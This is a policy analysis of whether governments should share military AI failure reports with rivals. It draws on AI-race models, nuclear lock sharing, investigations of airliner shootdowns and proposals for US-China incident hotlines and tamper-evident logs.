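Stafford and colleagues come closest to addressing whether a safer rival is a gain. They published a preliminary version of their model in November 2022. In it, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

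They find that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the total risk because states become more willing to use it, an effect called risk compensation. In one example with fairly low enmity between two states, both always use their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 percent. Above about 20 percent, both hold back from using it while one is behind. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make each attempt safer but a disaster more likely overall.

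This is less of a problem when enmity is high, because the states may already be using their riskiest versions. A bitter rival that is behind but can still win is particularly dangerous because it can compete only by taking risks. It may act more carefully if it catches up, so helping it can reduce the risk to both sides, although helping a rival that was too far behind to compete can increase the risk.

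The same general results hold in a version where a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it. Stafford and colleagues illustrate such harm with Danzig's figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil as the US military modernized its aircraft during the Second World War.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The participants were playing a simplified game, so the result is only weak evidence of what a defence ministry would do.

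### What the models can say about failure reports

None of these models includes a failure report. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. vary what competitors know about capabilities, while Stafford et al. vary how safe a technology is. A rival in these models cannot use a disclosed weakness to attack the sender, the danger that Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control highlights.

The models also assume that competitors give up performance for safety. With failure reports, the worry is often that the same repair may improve both. If a navy succeeds in correcting its drone's classifier, the drone will be better at both sparing fishermen and recognizing rockets.

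Risk compensation does apply to failure reports. If a rival has kept a drone in storage because it fires at the wrong boats, a report that helps fix most of the errors might persuade the rival to deploy it. Suppose the drone would cause ten accidents a year without the repair and three with it. The report would prevent seven accidents a year if the drone was already at sea, but would lead to three if it would otherwise have stayed in storage. A sender should therefore find out whether the rival already uses the system.

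Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until they can reduce the danger substantially. For failure reports, this would mean favouring a complete remedy over a partial one, at least for weapons the rival has not yet deployed.

A failure report also reveals something about the sender's capability. If it shows that the sender is struggling, a rival might feel less pressure to rush its own system into service, or might see a chance to overtake. The models support either outcome, depending on their assumptions. Guest and Williams think the evidence on racing is too uncertain to be the main reason for keeping capabilities secret, and that the direct danger to national security is a stronger reason.

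*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a leading state shares some of its discoveries and the state behind it agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Because the leader has already tested what it shares, the other state can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader has a reason to keep its promise to share, since the other state could start racing again.

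An exchange of failure reports might work similarly if the sender demanded restraint as well as information. For example, it could share a lesson about false targets in return for the rival's promise to keep armed drones away from the sender's fishing grounds. But the model is about sharing useful technology, and a sender that revealed its own weakness would also need to trust the rival not to exploit it.

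### Electronic locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s the United States judged that it would benefit from a safer rival. It had begun to fit some of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks, called permissive action links, so that a person who seized a locked weapon could not use it without a secret code. It let the Soviet Union know about these locks.

By the calculation above, the United States had a great deal to gain, because an unauthorized Soviet launch could have killed huge numbers of Americans. Sharing the idea gave the Soviets little military advantage, since a lock doesn't make a missile more accurate or increase its range. It may even make the weapon slower to use, and Stafford and colleagues include these locks among the ways states give up military capability for safety.

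The United States shared a safeguard with Soviet officials, who could learn that a lock was possible without learning the codes or how to defeat an American one. A failure report on the same subject might have identified warheads that had no lock, or described a lock that had failed. The case therefore supports telling a rival how to prevent accidents, but gives little support for telling it how one's own weapons fail. It also doesn't show how much the disclosure changed Soviet practice.

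A military AI equivalent might be a reliable way to make a drone return home when it loses its radio link, or a rule that crews check the camera image before firing. Some AI safeguards would be harder to separate from military performance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology. A better method for measuring a classifier's uncertainty could prevent accidental shootings, but the rival could also use it to improve its targeting, surveillance and logistics.

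### Civilians and a state's own forces

The calculation above ignores harm to foreigners unless it affects the sender. Many people would object that a fisherman's life matters equally whichever navy's drone kills him. If a government knows that a rival's drones are likely to shoot at civilians, and could prevent it with a short warning, it needs to justify staying silent. The objection is especially strong when the victims are from a third country and have no part in the rivalry.

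Counting harm to foreign civilians can change the result. Suppose a report would prevent 100 units of harm, 10 of them to the sender and 50 to foreign civilians, and sending it would again do the sender 30 units of harm. A government that counted only its own losses would keep the report secret, since sending it would bring a net loss of 20 units. If it gave harm to foreign civilians half the weight of harm to its own people, it would count another 25 units of benefit, and sending the report would bring a net gain of 5.

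The main reply is that a state has a special duty to the people it sends to fight. Soldiers cannot choose their equipment or decide what their government tells the enemy. If officials reveal that a drone misses vehicles in low sun, soldiers relying on it may die in an ambush. Soldiers put at risk this way could reasonably feel betrayed, even if the report saved more people elsewhere.

This duty is a good reason to withhold the conditions that trigger an unrepaired failure, but a weaker reason to withhold a safeguard that can be shared without exposing anyone. The duty can also favour sharing, because a rival's malfunctioning weapon may kill the sender's own sailors.

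## Whether the rival would report truthfully

A government that shares its failure reports gets little back if its rival's reports are false or leave out the worst failures. Leaving failures out is the easiest way to mislead. From abroad, a navy that had 20 serious drone failures in a year but reported five looks the same as one that had only five. The navy with 20 failures might have hidden the other 15 to protect the drone or avoid embarrassment, or its officers might never have told headquarters about them.

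A government could also blame software for an attack it intended. It might fire on a foreign patrol boat to see how the other side reacts, then call the shot a malfunction if the reaction is stronger than it expected. The excuse would be hard to disprove, because even an honest government can't always explain why a trained model made a mistake.

A false report could even sabotage the rival's engineering. In the squid-boat case, the navy might claim that it fixed the fault by teaching its software to ignore any sudden row of lights. If the rival copied this fix, its own drones might ignore rockets. Careful engineers would catch the problem by testing the new software on footage of real launches. They can check a technical lesson this way without trusting the sender, but testing their own drones can't show whether a foreign captain meant to fire.

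### What makes a claim of accident believable

Suppose a drone fires on a ship, and the ship's government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it was an accident. The drone's owner then says it was. If the owner would say this after 95 percent of real accidents and 80 percent of intended attacks, then by Bayes' rule the chance of an accident rises only to (0.4 × 0.95) ÷ (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.8), or 44 percent. The statement changes the estimate very little because the owner would probably have said the same thing after an intended attack.

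Physical evidence is harder to fake. If the owner could produce convincing records after 80 percent of accidents, but could forge them after only 10 percent of attacks, producing them would raise the chance of an accident from 40 to 84 percent. Failing to produce them would lower it to 13 percent. An honest government that kept poor records would therefore look guilty. (These figures are invented.)

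A claim also becomes more believable if the sender backs it with a sacrifice that a liar would be unwilling to make. Compensation is a fairly weak signal from a rich country, which might consider a few million dollars a small price for a successful attack. Grounding every drone of the same type is a stronger signal, because a government planning more attacks would want to keep them flying.

A state that expects to keep exchanging reports has something to lose by lying. If the exchange is worth 20 units to it over the next ten years, and a lie would gain it 8, it benefits from lying unless the chance of being caught and losing the exchange is above 40 percent. In a crisis, the same lie might gain it 30 units, more than the whole exchange is worth, and then even certain discovery would not deter it. A record of honest reports about small incidents is therefore weaker evidence that the state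 would report truthfully about a shooting that could start a war.

The closest historical record comes from investigations of airliners that armed forces shot down. Each government had to account for a weapon that hit the wrong target, often to countries it considered enemies. But none of the weapons used a trained model, and the deaths of civilians from several countries brought more pressure to explain than a damaged warship would.

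### Korean Air Lines Flight 007

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed far off course on its way from Alaska to Seoul. The Soviet government first said that an unidentified aircraft had entered its airspace and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. Five days later it admitted that its fighter had stopped the flight, but insisted that the airliner had been spying.

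Soviet searchers found the flight recorders that autumn and told nobody abroad. According to memos that Russia released in 1992, officials advised the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, to keep the recorders secret because Western governments could use the data to support their own account. Soviet crews had also pretended to still be searching, to mislead the Americans and Japanese. Russia gave the tapes to ICAO in January 1993, more than nine years after the crash.

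ICAO's second report, later that year, concluded that the crew did not notice that the autopilot was holding a constant compass heading instead of following the planned route. It also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American reconnaissance plane without making every effort to identify it.

The tapes recorded how the airliner flew and what its crew said. They contained almost nothing an enemy could have used against Soviet air defences, so military secrecy is a poor explanation for hiding them, and Moscow was mainly protecting its account of what happened.

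The American disclosures were more sensitive. Five days after the crash, the United States played intercepted Soviet radio messages at the UN Security Council. The recordings helped force Moscow's admission, but they also confirmed that listening posts in Japan could hear Soviet pilots talking to their controllers. Washington's first account also had a mistake, saying that the fighter pilot had given no warning. A revised transcript a few days later included his statement that he was firing bursts from his cannon.

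### Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. That day, Admiral William Crowe, the most senior American officer, told reporters that the aircraft had been outside the civilian air corridor, descending, and flying fast towards the ship.

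The Navy's own inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, contradicted most of this within weeks. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded its radar data, and the tapes showed that the airliner had been climbing inside the corridor and sending a civilian identification code. Crowe seems to have repeated what the crew believed. A first report can be false without anyone lying, and in this case investigators used the system's records to correct the crew's account.

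The Pentagon published the inquiry on 19 August 1988, with some passages removed. ICAO's own investigation relied heavily on the Navy's findings for events aboard the ship, but it added the useful safety lesson that the American warships could not listen to ordinary air traffic control frequencies. American officials had placed the Vincennes in international waters in 1988, but in 1992 Crowe acknowledged that it had been in Iranian waters.

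Fogarty's report included at least one detail that an enemy might have used. The crew had linked the airliner to a military identification code, which investigators thought probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport where the airliner took off. An operator had apparently left the equipment's listening window on the airport instead of moving it with the airliner. Someone who wanted an American ship to fire at a civilian aircraft could have tried to recreate the mix-up with a military transponder. No public evidence shows that anyone did, and the Navy could reduce the danger by training operators to move the window.

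This was the fullest military disclosure of these cases, and it gave other navies a good account of how a crew under stress can misread correct data. But it did not persuade Iran, the government that most needed convincing. Iran continued to say that the attack was deliberate and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, when Washington agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

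### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, a missile unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation. Iran at first denied responsibility. Canada said publicly on 9 January that an Iranian missile had hit the plane, and on 11 January Iran admitted shooting it down.

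That July, Iran's civil aviation organisation released an unusually detailed technical factual report. According to AIN's *Iran says air defense system failings caused PS752 shootdown* (2020), the missile unit had recently moved and the crew had not accounted for the move. The report blamed human error in aligning the radar for a "107-degree error" that started a chain of further mistakes, according to Agence France-Presse's *Iran blames misaligned radar shooting down Ukrainian jet*. Iran's final report, in March 2021, put the error at 105 degrees and said the operator had fired without permission after failing to reach his commanders.

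Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had limited access to the evidence. Fox and Van Themsche (2021) wrote in *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* that two investigators from Canada's Transportation Safety Board spent six days in Tehran, where they examined the wreckage and met Iranian investigators. Canadian specialists also attended when investigators in Paris read the flight recorders, but Iran did not let them listen to the cockpit recording or use the flight data directly. Iran gave Canada more access than Annex 13 required, but less than Canada had asked for.

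Fox and Van Themsche thought the misalignment was a plausible explanation, but said Iran had provided no evidence for it. The final report left out:

- how the misalignment happened and what the crew did to check the radar
- the operator's training and experience
- why communication with commanders failed
- what the Revolutionary Guards had changed to prevent another such shooting

Iran's investigators said military activities were outside the scope of an Annex 13 investigation. Canada's government disagreed. Reuters' *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* (2021) quotes its statement that the report "appears incomplete".

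A separate Canadian team used classified intelligence and experts on the weapon to check Iran's account. Its findings appeared in June 2021 in the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*. The team concluded that a misalignment of 105 degrees would probably have made the airliner seem to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, rather than from the airport to the southeast. It thought the operator had probably mistaken the plane for a threat, and it found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack.

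But the team rejected Iran's suggestion that one operator was to blame. Iran said the unit had moved at 04:54, and four other airliners took off between then and the departure of Flight 752 at 06:12. If the radar was already misaligned, those flights would also have seemed to come from the wrong direction. The operator was supposed to ask his commanders about each unknown aircraft, so they should have had several chances to notice the error. Iran said the unit had been on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, but the team doubted this because Iran's forces were on their highest alert.

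Canada accepted part of the account given by Iran, an adversary, because it could check the claim against its own knowledge of the weapon. Iran's word had little credibility, especially after its early denial and the bulldozing of the crash site before investigators arrived.

The angle of the misalignment would not have helped an attacker much, because it describes one crew's mistake on one night, and an enemy pilot can't misalign an Iranian launcher. The failed communication is more sensitive. Iranian officers suggested that too much traffic might have overloaded the command system, and the Canadian team found this consistent with its own assessment. An enemy could try to cause such an overload by sending many decoys at once. A full account of Iran's backup communications would have helped Canada judge whether the explanation was true, but it would also have helped an enemy plan that kind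 of attack.

Iran may have withheld these details for security, to protect senior officers, or both. Outsiders who see only the omission cannot tell which.

### China Eastern Flight 5735

China has withheld the findings on even a civilian accident, the crash of China Eastern Flight 5735 in March 2022. Its aviation regulator issued brief updates saying that it had found no fault with the aircraft before take-off and that the crew were qualified and rested. The last update appeared in March 2024, and in March 2026 Casey Hall of Reuters reported that the regulator had missed its annual update for the second year in a row.

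AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns* reported that the regulator had cited national security in refusing a public request for information. Bloomberg's *Fatal 2022 China Plane Crash Points to Deliberate Fuel Cutoff* (2026) also gave national security as China's reason for not releasing a final report. It is unclear what secret a civil airliner's crash would reveal. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Data suggest struggle in cockpit before deadly China Eastern plane crash* (2026), a New York Times story, suggests another reason may be that Chinese leaders see news of major disasters as a threat to social stability.

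The United States made the most important evidence public. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had read the damaged flight data recorder in its Washington laboratory. The agency dated its report 1 July 2022 but released it only on 1 May 2026, after a freedom of information request, according to the Associated Press's *New data on 2022 China plane crash suggests cockpit struggle and fuel cut*.

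The data show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to cutoff at the same moment, while the plane was cruising at 29,000 feet. A pilot has to pull each switch up before moving it, as AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off ahead of deadly 2022 crash* explains, so an accidental knock is unlikely. The plane then dived and rolled over. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, thought back-and-forth movements of the control wheel suggested a struggle between two people. John Cox, a safety consultant, agreed that the evidence pointed that way but did not think it conclusive. The cockpit voice recording might settle the question, but the NTSB left its release to China.

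China's updates could have been accurate in every sentence and still misleading, because they left out the fuel switches. A rival could write failure reports the same way. The case also shows the value of giving another country a copy of the data, since China could delay its own report but could not keep the recorder's contents secret permanently. Even so, the public waited more than four years for that information, and China does not appear to have published a final report since.

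### Calls that nobody answered

A truthful explanation may arrive too late to prevent retaliation, or the other side may refuse to hear it. The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008. Elmgren and Koh report that American calls on the 1998 line went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001.

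The embassy bombing also shows that a rival may not believe an explanation. American aircraft hit the building during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese citizens. Washington said it had meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office nearby. In June 1999 it sent a senior diplomat, Thomas Pickering, to Beijing to explain how the CIA had used an unsuitable method to locate the office, and why the databases that should have caught the mistake listed the embassy at an old address. China called the explanation unconvincing. The United States later paid compensation, and the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined others. Many people in China still believe the attack was deliberate.

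The defence link requires 48 hours' notice, so the navy in the squid-boat case might fire at 02:10 on a Monday and have to wait until early Wednesday to explain itself. An embassy could pass on a message sooner, but its staff might know nothing about image-recognition software. Political disputes have also disrupted the defence link. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China cancelled several related military talks. It never formally suspended the link, but Elmgren and Koh say the link became effectively unusable.

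In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, reportedly used the defence link to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) cites the call as a sign that hotlines can reduce tension, but notes that most such conversations are secret, which makes their overall value hard to judge.

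Ruhl suggests an agreement on AI incidents modelled on the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other about certain nuclear accidents and planned missile launches. The AI version could also require advance notice of new AI-enabled military systems, which might make a later claim of misidentification easier to believe. Ruhl also argues that both governments would need to become accustomed to the hotline before a crisis.

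### Proving that an AI attack was an accident

American and Chinese experts have discussed this problem in unofficial talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, published in May 2024, describes an exercise in which one country's weapon hits another's plane and kills the pilot because of an algorithm's mistake. A former senior American official said the participants quickly saw that "nobody's going to believe either side" if it claimed an accident. A military could not prove the claim unless it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on making its technology transparent.

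This is evidence of what experienced participants expect, not of how a real government would react, though it fits the airline cases fairly well. Iran did not believe an American account backed by radar recordings, and Canada accepted the misalignment only after checking it.

A weapon's safety records can also count against its owner. The same official recalled a Chinese participant proposing, perhaps as a joke, that a safety level of 75 percent was good enough. Even if a government could prove that it had not ordered a particular shot, its rival might still hold it responsible for knowingly using a weapon with a one-in-four chance of an accident. The two sides would need to agree roughly how much testing a weapon needs before its owner can call a failure an accident.

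They could also agree in advance which log data a state would show after an incident. For the drone that mistook squid lamps for rockets, the choices might look like this:

| Log data | What it could help prove | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Camera footage from the minute before the shots | The lamps came on just before the alarm | The camera's range and sharpness, and the trigger for the mistake |
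| The software's labels and confidence scores | The software changed its label from harmless to armed | How sure the software must be before it raises an alarm |
| Orders and messages on the frigate | Nobody planned the attack beforehand | Who can order warning shots, and how quickly |
| Software version and test records | The crew used approved software with no known fault of this kind | How well the drone performs, and which other ships may share the fault |

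The messages would probably be the best evidence of intent, but many navies would refuse to show them. The footage might be easier to release, since the fishermen already know when they switched on their lamps. Sharing the confidence scores before the system is repaired would be dangerous, because an attacker could use them to judge how closely a decoy must resemble a rocket launcher.

A rival would also need to know that nobody had altered the logs. The navy could compute a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from each file and send only the code to the rival soon after the recording. Even a tiny change to the file would produce a different code. If the navy adds a long random number to each file first, the rival has no practical way to work out the contents from the code. After an incident, the navy could hand over one minute of data, and the rival could check it against the earlier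 code. Sending a code every hour, even when no drone was flying, would hide how often the navy used its drones.

The code would prove only that the file had not changed since the navy sent the code. A government planning an attack could record false data from the start. But the false data would have to match whatever the rival's own ships, satellites and fishermen had seen, which would be harder than making up an excuse afterwards. The navy could also refuse to show the file, so the rival would have to decide beforehand how to treat a refusal.

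A laboratory in a third country could examine the most sensitive data and report only whether it supported the rival's explanation. Specialists in Paris read the recorders from both the Korean and the Ukrainian airliners. A military drone's records would need much better protection from spies.

In 2024 participants in the unofficial talks were working on standards for investigating an accident after a death or the loss of a major asset, such as a tank or a ship. The former official doubted that China would let American investigators examine one of its weapons, and expected Washington to be just as unwilling. The standards would therefore have to reassure a rival that the owner would find the cause itself and keep the weapon out of service until the fault was fixed. A rival could check from a distance that the weapon stayed out of service, by watching whether the frigate launched its drones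 again.
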